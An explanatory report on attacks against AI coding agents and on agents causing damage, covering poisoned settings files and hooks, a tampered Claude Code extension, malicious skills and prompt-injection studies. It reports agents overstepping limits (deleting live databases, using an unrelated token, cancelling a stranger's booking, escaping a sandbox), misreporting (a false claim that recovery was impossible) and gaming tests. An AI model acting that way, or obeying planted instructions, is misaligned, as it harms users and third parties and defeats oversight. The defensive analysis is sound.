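npm has removed the package. OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded publicly by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Forever Security says that there is nothing for them to patch because the agents did what their makers built them to do. This is right about reading instruction files in general, but it lets the makers off too lightly. They could refuse to trust a folder that websites can write to, or stop an agent from changing its own settings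 without a person's approval. Microsoft treated Copilot's ability to switch off its own prompts as a vulnerability and issued a fix, although Copilot, too, was only following text in its context.

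## How do attackers use configuration files, extensions and packages?

Prompt injection succeeds only if the model acts on the attacker's text. Attackers can avoid relying on the model by putting their code in a file that the client, the editor or the operating system runs directly, such as a project's settings file, an editor extension or a software package. Even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent these attacks, because the code may run before the model receives anything. The evidence of real victims is also firmer than for prompt injection. In 2026, a suspected North Korean group used Claude Code settings files against cryptocurrency companies, and an attacker offered Cursor users a tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours.

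### What runs without the model

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the files around a coding agent into those that execute, instruct, connect and extend. Files that instruct, such as AGENTS.md, work only through the model, while most of the others can work without it.

| What the attacker controls | When it takes effect | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in a settings file | At a set moment, such as the start of a session | The client runs the command |
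| MCP server entry | When the client connects to the server | The client starts the server's program |
| Address setting | At every request | The client sends the context to the attacker's server |
| Editor task file | Often when someone opens the folder | The editor runs the command |
| Extension | When the editor loads it | The editor runs the extension's code |
| Package | During installation | The package manager runs the install script |
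| Instruction file | When the agent reads it | The model, if it complies |

Claude Code reads hooks from `.claude/settings.json`, a file in the project folder. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that Anthropic, in its documentation, expects teams to store this file in the shared repository so that everyone has the same configuration. A team might use a hook to prepare the test environment whenever a session starts. But anyone who can change the repository can add a hook that runs a command on the computer of every colleague who starts Claude Code in that project.

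Suppose the developer with the failing test has just downloaded the web application from such a repository. When the developer starts Claude Code, the client runs the hook's command before the developer has typed a request. Permission prompts don't help, because they cover actions the model initiates, and the client runs this command without the model's involvement.

An MCP server entry can have the same effect. Many MCP servers run on the developer's own machine, and their entries contain the command that starts them, so an attacker who writes an entry can choose what command runs there. Even a server that looks harmless at first can misuse the data the agent later passes to it.

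A project's settings can redirect Claude Code's traffic without running any code. If they change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, Claude Code sends its requests and the user's login token to another server, as in Forever Security's test. The agent may seem to work normally, because the other server can pass each request on to Anthropic and return the answer. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two unrelated settings files that did this in samples uploaded to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. Both files contained an API key and sent Claude Code's traffic to a third-party proxy. The settings also turned off telemetry, error reports and cost warnings.

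Customers of unauthorised resellers may have installed these configuration files on purpose, to get cheap access to Claude. That would be a more ordinary explanation than an attack, though the files have been described as suspicious and their effect as indistinguishable from malware. These customers would still be trusting an unknown company with their code. The company behind one of the proxies has no verifiable legal entity, takes only cryptocurrency, and can be reached only through Discord and Telegram.

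### The Check Point flaws

The security company Check Point found vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852) in how Claude Code handled project settings. According to SRA's *TIGR Threat Watch*, a malicious project could use them to run commands on a developer's machine and steal their Anthropic API key. Anyone with the key can use Claude at the owner's expense.

SRA calls the flaws critical, while OffSeq's *Claude Code Flaws Exposed Developer Devices to Silent Hacking* rates them medium, partly because they are harder to exploit than many others. The attacker has to get someone to use a malicious project. This is much less of an obstacle with developers than with most computer users, because developers often download strangers' projects. OffSeq knew of no attacks using the flaws and says Anthropic has patched them.

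The patches didn't remove hooks or MCP servers, which many teams rely on. An attacker who has permission to edit a trusted repository therefore doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE

The clearest case of this comes from the 16 November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and involves a group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), the group is also known as UNC1069 and MASAN, and broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

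The break-ins began with the attackers tricking people, not agents. Cornelißen recounts that they set up fake recruiter profiles on job sites, with profile pictures that Google considered recognisably AI-generated. The recruiters sent their targets to fake meeting pages, which reported a technical problem and offered a "diagnostic" script to fix it, a trick security researchers call ClickFix. Running the script gave the attackers access.

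The attackers then moved into the companies' internal code repositories and altered `.claude/settings.json` so that Claude Code downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME whenever it started. Colleagues who checked out an altered repository and opened Claude Code there infected their own computers. The attackers named their GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot to avoid attention.

SOMBERMEME is malware that an outsider installed to get into the victims' machines, so "backdoor" fits it much better than it fits Anthropic's hidden marker. Anthropic wasn't responsible, and the model played no known part. A prompt asking whether to trust the project probably wouldn't have helped, because the employees had good reason to trust their employer's repository.

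Banning coding agents wouldn't have prevented the initial break-ins. Attackers who can edit a company's repository can also alter its build scripts, which developers run often. The settings file gave them another place to put a command, where reviewers may be less likely to recognize it and where it takes effect when developers start their everyday work. The technique seems to have been new for this group. An earlier Google Cloud report on UNC1069 describes a hijacked Telegram account, a fake Zoom meeting and a ClickFix lure, followed by seven families of more conventional malware.

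The account relies on Google's investigation. Cornelißen notes that Google doesn't specify which type of hook the attackers used and gives no technical indicators for SOMBERMEME. Other companies therefore can't scan for the malware from Google's description, though they can search the history of their settings files for commands that nobody recognises. The link to North Korea is also uncertain. Bureau of AI and EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) both call the group "suspected".

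Attackers can send a malicious project directly to job applicants. In March 2026, someone uploaded a task file to VirusTotal. It came from a folder named "coding-challenge", which also contained a folder for Cursor's settings. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra explain that an editor such as VS Code reads the file when the user opens the project. The file then makes the computer download code from GitHub and run it in memory, which leaves fewer traces on the disk. The downloads were disguised as legitimate tools such as NVIDIA's CUDA, and the attack closely resembled campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, confirmed that the file was malicious, but nobody has said how many applicants opened it.

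### Malware that plants settings files

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's attackers edited the settings after breaking in, but malware can also do this automatically. Eventus Security describes a worm called Miasma that spreads through open-source JavaScript repositories. It uses a forged commit (a recorded change to a project) to add configuration files that trigger a command when a developer opens the project in an AI assistant or an editor. The malware steals cloud credentials and other secrets, and the attackers use the stolen tokens to reach more systems, so each infected developer may give them access to more repositories.

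Google Threat Intelligence Group described similar methods in its 8 September warning about coding tools, published in an earlier edition of the tracker subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google singled out UNC6780, a financially motivated group that has compromised packages on npm, PyPI (the main Python registry) and Docker Hub (a store of ready-made software containers). Google Cloud had already reported in May that the group, also called TeamPCP, had begun to target AI environments and the software they depend on.

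UNC6780's malware, Dustmaker, steals credentials and places or alters files in the hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use. These folders often contain generated files that few people read, so the malware attracts little notice.

Dustmaker can also read tokens from the memory of the temporary machines that run GitHub Actions jobs. The group uses these tokens to publish altered packages, which pass automated trust checks because they appear to come from the right place. Tying releases to the build, a popular defence that Cline adopted after its own break-in, makes old stolen tokens useless but doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who is already inside the build.

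Coker reports that UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Thieves resell access to the stolen accounts, and the victims get the bill. Cornelißen cites Google figures showing charges of more than $100,000 a day in some cases and up to $1 million before the victim noticed. In one case, the thieves made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second. A developer's API key can therefore be worth stealing even if the thief has no interest in the code on the laptop.

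Attackers also target tools that connect agents to models. LiteLLM is a gateway that many programs can use to reach models, and it handles their keys. Cornelißen points out that its version 1.107.0, from October 2026, stole credentials. Such a package can collect keys without altering any project.

Google also argued in September that, by speeding up development, AI assistants have probably reduced scrutiny of outside packages. This is plausible, since an agent can add several packages before anyone looks at the first, but it is a judgement about likely causes, and supply-chain attacks were common before coding agents. The findings on Dustmaker are stronger evidence because they describe what particular malware does.

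### The tampered Claude Code extension

Cursor is based on Microsoft's VS Code and can run many of the same extensions, including one for Claude Code. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace began distributing copies of that extension that contained an attacker's code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the exposure lasted just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

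Anthropic had not published these copies, and the attacker had not broken into Anthropic. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, traces the attack to a different company:

1. **A supplier exposed a key.** Cursor had given Fireworks, a company that provides model training and inference, a key to some of its stored data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it.
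2. **The attacker copied agent traces.** These are records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. A few contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. **Those credentials opened other systems.** The attacker reached some of Cursor's online tools, which held archived source code, customer support data and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
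4. **The attacker replaced the extension.** A stolen credential allowed the attacker to place tampered copies in the cache that served the marketplace.

Some companies keep coding sessions, including the contents of files the agent read, to train new models. A password in one of those files can leak from the archive long after the session ends. Cursor says fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed this way, but a few credentials were enough to continue the attack.

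#### What the extension did

The malicious code collected details including the computer's name, username, operating system, Git email address and public IP address. It also collected the names of environment variables, where developers often keep secrets, but apparently not their values.

It then tried to give the attacker permanent access through SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to turn on the computer's SSH service and open a reverse tunnel. In a reverse tunnel, the victim's computer connects out to the attacker, who can log in through that connection. This gets around firewalls that block only incoming connections. A background script retried the tunnel about once a minute.

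The attacker labelled the key `svc-telemetry` and gave the background tasks names that suggested system monitoring, so anyone who glanced at them might have mistaken them for ordinary parts of the computer.

Most of the attempts to open a usable backdoor failed because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which Cursor says the extension didn't have on most Macs and Windows computers. But developers who had already switched on SSH may not have had this protection. Even where the backdoor failed, the extension added the key, installed the background scripts and sent the computer's details to the attacker.

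Uninstalling the extension wasn't enough, because the scripts ran separately from it. Cursor advised affected users to remove the key and the scripts, consider rebuilding the machine, and replace any credentials accessible from it.

#### Who was affected

Cursor says at most 5,000 users received the tampered copies. It based that limit on requests for certain cached versions that day, so the figure doesn't measure how many computers ran the code.

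Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313. Cursor added 2.1.312 the next day, according to *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the notice. Someone with 2.1.312 who checked only the version number on the first day would have wrongly concluded that they were safe. A search for the attacker's key, which Cursor also recommended, would have found either version. The affected packages were for Windows and macOS. Cursor's published indicators also include Linux files, so the malware was written with Linux in mind, but Cursor lists no tampered Linux package. Version 2.1.314 replaced the compromised extension, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

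Cursor found no tampering with any other extension, its own app or its official updates. The malware was never on Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes extensions, and the attacker did not reach customers' code repositories. The stolen traces did include coding sessions from some users who never installed the extension. Cursor says these were fewer than 0.05% of users and that it contacted each of them.

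These findings about Cursor's failure come from Cursor itself, which hired outside investigators to support the work. The company has been fairly open about embarrassing details, such as the credentials left in the traces. It last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

Checking that the extension came from Anthropic would have told a user little, because the altered copies also carried Anthropic's name. Examining the genuine extension on Open VSX would not have helped either, because the attacker changed the files after they left Open VSX. Developers who install such an extension depend on the company that wrote it, the registry, the marketplace and those companies' suppliers. In this case, the weak point was a supplier that few Cursor users had reason to know about.

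The case also complicates the usual advice to update quickly. China's NVDB told Claude Code users to upgrade to remove the marker, which made sense for that problem. But on 29 October, updating through Cursor's marketplace could install the malware, and users who waited a day would have avoided it.

### Skills and other add-ons

An extension can pick up unwanted code without an attack on its maker. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a VS Code extension for software testing that contained "peacenotwar", protest software from 2022 that had spread through a popular JavaScript library. Peacenotwar wrote an empty file named with a political message. The effect was trivial, but more than a week after someone uploaded the extension, none of VirusTotal's scanners had flagged it. A public AI coding assistant, probably not malicious, silently read the user's clipboard and sent the contents to a remote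 server. Developers often copy passwords, so even a well-meant feature like this could leak them.

Agents can also load *skills*, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. Like other instruction files, they work by instructing the model, but users install them as add-ons. One skill in the Google collection instructed the agent to send API keys and configuration files to an outside server as "maintenance", and not to tell the user, supposedly to avoid confusing them. The file had circulated for almost two months without any scanner flagging it. It is unknown whether any agent obeyed it.

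Conventional scanners do poorly on malicious skills and settings files because they look for known malicious code, and these files can be valid text. Google used an AI system, Code Insight, to describe what each file was meant to do. Google sells security products based on Code Insight, and *Beyond source code* reports selected successes but no error rates. Its examples show that older scanners miss some of these files, but not how many harmless files Code Insight would flag.

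### Names that nobody has registered

Attackers can sometimes register a name that developers or their tools already expect to exist, instead of tampering with a popular product.

Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae are based on VS Code and inherited its list of recommended extensions. But they get their extensions from Open VSX, where some of the recommended ones didn't exist. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, the security company Koi found that anyone could have claimed the missing names. The editors would then have recommended the attacker's extension.

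A post on Cursor's forum, *Flawed extension scanning*, describes what seems to be a real case. The poster used an extension called vscode-checkpoints in VS Code. When Cursor imported the poster's extensions, it installed one with the same name from Open VSX, where someone else had claimed the name. The poster decoded the program with help from a language model and concluded that it sent data to an outside website. This is one person's analysis, but the mechanism matches Koi's warning.

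Attackers can similarly exploit package names that language models invent. In the study of older models that ANSSI and BSI cited, almost a fifth of the package names were invented. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which false names come up repeatedly, and register those. Names that a model invents only once are of little use, because the attacker has to register the package before a victim tries to install it.

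The rate for current agents may well be lower. An agent can also look up a package before using it, and if it tries to install one that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can choose another. These checks fail once an attacker has registered the name, because the lookup and installation both succeed. The package manager then runs the attacker's script with the same access as the agent's command.

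No public data show how often agents install packages whose names were invented by a model and then registered by an attacker. The closest evidence is the experiment with llms.txt files, in which agents helped install packages under newly registered names. Those names came from websites rather than from a model, but an attacker can register an unclaimed name just as easily in either case.

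## What damage do agents do when nobody attacks them?

An agent can destroy data even if nobody has tampered with its model, its context or its packages. In the two best-known cases, an agent deleted a company's live database during routine work, against its instructions. Both companies got their data back through the services that hosted it. Nobody knows how often such losses happen, because the available tests don't measure that.

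### How an agent oversteps

Suppose the failing test from the earlier example needs a database, and the developer asks the agent to delete old test records first. If the project's settings point to the live customer database and the agent mistakes it for a test copy, it deletes real records because it has misread the scope of the task, even though the command itself may have no technical errors.

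If a database refuses the connection, an agent may search the disk for a password and use one that the developer saved for another purpose. If a damaged file blocks the setup, the agent may delete it instead of reporting the problem. It may also rewrite a test so that it passes, a form of specification gaming that the developer would not have allowed.

Training helps explain such behaviour. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching its goal. If the automatic check covers only the result, a shortcut can get as much reward as proper work.

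Agents also lack knowledge that people take for granted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that an agent often doesn't know the difference between "production", the live system that customers use, and "staging", a copy for testing, or has it wrong. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Abdelwahab works for Railway, the hosting company in one of the cases below, and Railway had reason to stress the agent's part in the loss.

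Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts, which give a rough idea of what users complain about. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories. About 43% involved overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 1.4% misuse of credentials. About 79% of the reports described negligible or minor harm, and 121 (3.4%) described severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports. People are more likely to post when something goes wrong, and the collection doesn't count sessions in which nothing did, so it can't show how common these incidents are.

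### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build and run software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that both the app and its database were on Replit, so the agent worked in the same place as the live data.

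Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) also cites a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live database anyway. Lemkin said it then made up reports and user data, and told him recovery was impossible.

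That last claim was false, and Replit recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that could undo database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent instead of checking. A false report like this can make a recoverable loss permanent if the user gives up or overwrites the remaining data.

People disagreed about how much of this was Lemkin's fault. He asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* takes the episode as a sign that people who build software this way may overestimate what agents can do. Lemkin could have read the guide and kept the live data away from the experiment. But he had clearly ordered a code freeze, and nothing in the product enforced it. The order was only a message in the model's context, so the model could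 ignore it. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that Replit's chief executive responded to the loss.

The case is now history, since the models of July 2025 are several generations old. A newer model did something similar the following spring.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, described how Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which Railway hosted. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

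The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Crane, it went through these steps:

1. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database.
2. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
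3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held production data.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway's API required no confirmation, and deleting the volume also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

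Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules warned the agent against destructive actions. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it afterwards, from a context that already contained the rules, the deletion and an angry question. An investigator could compare the rules it cited with the originals but could not confirm its account of what it had "guessed". The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" can't be confirmed either.

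#### What PocketOS got back

Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway later restored everything. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests, although the deletion did disrupt the weekend.

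Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS case. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as accepting some of the blame.

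#### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says Railway gave no warning that a token made for domains could delete databases, and that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab disputes the second point. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and PocketOS had used the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to choose and didn't make clear which kind to pick.

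Both accounts can be right. PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that could only change domains. A token for a single project might still have been able to delete that project's database, though one restricted to staging probably couldn't have.

Outsiders gave PocketOS more of the blame. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one user wrote that people would be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file". Another called the broad tokens dangerous. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the loss on a decision to give the agent access to production. If Crane's account is accurate, PocketOS made no such decision. It left a key where the agent could find it and didn't know what the key could do.

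Keeping the token in a file was careless, but developers commonly do this, and the token had apparently done no harm until the agent went looking for it. An ordinary script would never have done that. The resulting loss was hard to undo because Railway's API had no delay.

Cursor's safeguards are harder to assess. According to Cursor's documentation, which Crane quotes, guardrails "can stop" commands that would destroy production environments. But this deletion was a web request to an outside company, and a filter for file-deletion commands might well miss it. Crane also cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves.

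### The gym booking

A case in Australia shows the same behaviour outside programming. A man whom press reports call Andrew wanted to book a full fitness class and used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Cline attacker had installed on other people's machines. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026). It found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved places further ahead than the system allowed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the bookings were months beyond the limit, while AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, says weeks.

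Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an ABC News report in which the agent replied that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had "tested" this on the person in first place, and the cancellation had gone through, so Andrew was now third. AUSCERT says the agent later said it couldn't restore the other person's place.

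Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it to a stranger, which could not be undone. The harm was small, but much as at PocketOS, the agent found a capability that nobody had meant it to have and used it without asking.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on 11 August, the day after the ABC report. It called the case an example of specification gaming and repeated the Five Eyes advice on low-risk tasks and limited access, this time for individuals. It also recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those involving other people or outside services.

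The advice about low-risk tasks would not have helped here, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task. The danger came from a flaw in the gym's software that Andrew could not have known about. Requiring approval would have worked better, provided the request made clear that the agent was about to cancel someone else's booking. ASD also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit such flaws quickly. The person who lost a place had no control over the agent, so only the gym or Andrew could have protected them.

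### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

Tests can compare models under the same conditions, which incident reports can't. On 1 December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched a public record of its results, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way, including these:

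| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, agents had to free up space in a build cache shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A test that checked only the free space would have passed that agent.

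The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant ran only five times, so chance can affect the results. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but, according to Faisal, pays for the public ones itself.

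None of these percentages measures how often agents do damage. An agent that alters a scoring script has cheated, but it may not have damaged anyone's files. An agent can also do great damage by mistake. If the PocketOS agent really did mistake a production volume for a staging one, the deletion itself was an error, although using a token meant for something else might still count as crossing a boundary. The score also counts a trivial shortcut the same as deleting another team's work.

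The scenarios also give the agent an opportunity to cheat, which many everyday tasks may not, so the figures are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting losses. A score of 0.8%, for example, doesn't mean a developer should expect eight bad outcomes in every 1,000 requests.

Definitions also vary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action in its evaluations as cheating if it goes outside the test's scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses a language model to look for such actions and treats the results as lower bounds, because the model may miss some. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

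Even for a single model, how often agents cheat depends on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

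The habit also carried over to a different problem. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When several agents share a project, one bad shortcut in the shared history may therefore encourage more. But Vaid measured cheating on automated checks, which in practice would mean software that passes its tests without working properly, so the experiments don't show that agents copy each other's deletions.

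Agents that cheat on a test can harm outsiders. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber security benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. In August, AISI reported that during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

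### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on how the model behaved in safety tests, covers tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings. OpenAI found the model significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data, taking excessive access or getting around controls. This is good evidence of improvement between two models from one company, but users can't tell from it how often the newer model still does these things.

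Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests of destructive behaviour in Claude Code. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. These figures come from tests in which the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output (a prefill), so they measure how often a model behaves destructively from a chosen starting point, which may be much worse than the start of an ordinary session.

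Opus 4.6 was the model in both the PocketOS and gym cases. Its high rates in Anthropic's tests fit those incidents, but two cases can't show that it was more dangerous than its rivals, because they may only reflect how many people were using it.

Anthropic's monitoring found much lower rates, with attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. But a completion is a single response from the model, and one request to a coding agent can need hundreds. If a session took 200 completions and the true rate were 0.01%, about one session in 50 would include an attempt to get around a restriction, assuming the attempts were independent. The real figure could be far lower, or higher if the monitoring missed cases. Most attempts might also do no damage, since their effect depends on what the agent can access.

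## How much do broad permissions raise the risk?

Broad permissions let an agent do more harm. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the production database if its token had only allowed it to manage domains. But nobody has measured how much more often broad permissions lead to harm in ordinary use. The closest evidence is a test in which 19% of attacks on one model succeeded when Codex had full access, compared with 6% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. In the same test, almost no attacks on recent Claude models succeeded, even with permission checks off.

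### Four factors

For attacks through text that the agent reads, the expected loss is roughly a product of four factors:

*hostile texts read per year × chance that the model obeys one × chance that the client permits the action × damage per compromise*

Permissions affect the last two factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 10,000 documents a year, that 1 in 10,000 contains hostile instructions, and that the model follows them 5% of the time. The agent then reads one hostile document a year on average. If the client permits every action, the expected number of compromises is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If the client permits only a tenth of the actions that attackers ask for, the number falls to 0.005, or one every 200 years. A company with 1,000 such agents would expect 50 compromises a year in the first case and five in the second.

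Narrower permissions can also reduce the damage from each compromise. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a compromise costs $20,000 on a laptop full of keys and $2,000 in a container with one project. The expected yearly loss per agent then falls from $1,000 to $10.

The tenfold drop in compromises depends on attackers not knowing which actions the client permits. An attacker who does know will ask for a permitted one. The restriction then helps only if none of the permitted actions can do the damage, so halving the number of permitted commands doesn't necessarily halve the risk.

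The calculation for accidents replaces the first two factors with how often the agent oversteps on its own, and keeps the last two.

### How often agents meet hostile text

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions aimed at AI systems and hidden from human readers. It found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. With that rate in place of the invented 1 in 10,000, the first calculation gives 0.00015 compromises a year, or one every 6,600 years.

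Nakibly and Babo's result is probably too reassuring, because they looked only for text in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display. They didn't count attacks in visible text, code, commit messages or instruction files. They also had only a sample of the comments on issues and pull requests, and their automated filters may have missed some attacks.

The attacks were also very unevenly spread. Of the 43, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. An agent that read every new issue in the repository for Google's Gemini CLI would have encountered four attacks between March and August 2026. A developer working on an obscure private project might never encounter any. The researchers found attacks in README files, which a project's maintainers write, in four of the two million most popular repositories and in none of 250,000 new ones.

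Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the project and could choose actions the agent was able to carry out. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in issues the maintainers had closed.

### How often agents obey it

Published success rates for attacks on coding agents range from 0% to 84%. The tests use different models, clients, attacks and definitions of success.

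Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, ran a large early test on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 malicious instructions based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and hid them in coding rule files, which are instruction files that developers often download from strangers. They set both editors to run commands without asking. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor with automatic model selection. A program counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command didn't finish. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything intended.

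These figures are out of date, since the models are from the first half of 2025. The test also favored the attacker, because agents are supposed to follow rule files and the standard request included an instruction to do so. The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. In a smaller trial with 20 instructions, 15 succeeded in the standard form, but none did without the heading that labeled the command a mandatory first step.

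*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested newer models on projects with malicious text in their own files. When the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex but only 11.8% with the same model in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each figure seems to come from about 40 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap between two agents using the same model. The cause could be the system prompt, the tools or the restrictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of permissions.

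In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. When the attack was in an AGENTS.md file, the rate for Codex rose above 60%. Claude Code also scored much lower on useful work under attack, at 36.7% compared with 70.0% for Codex. An agent that completes less of its work may also have fewer chances to follow an attacker's instructions.

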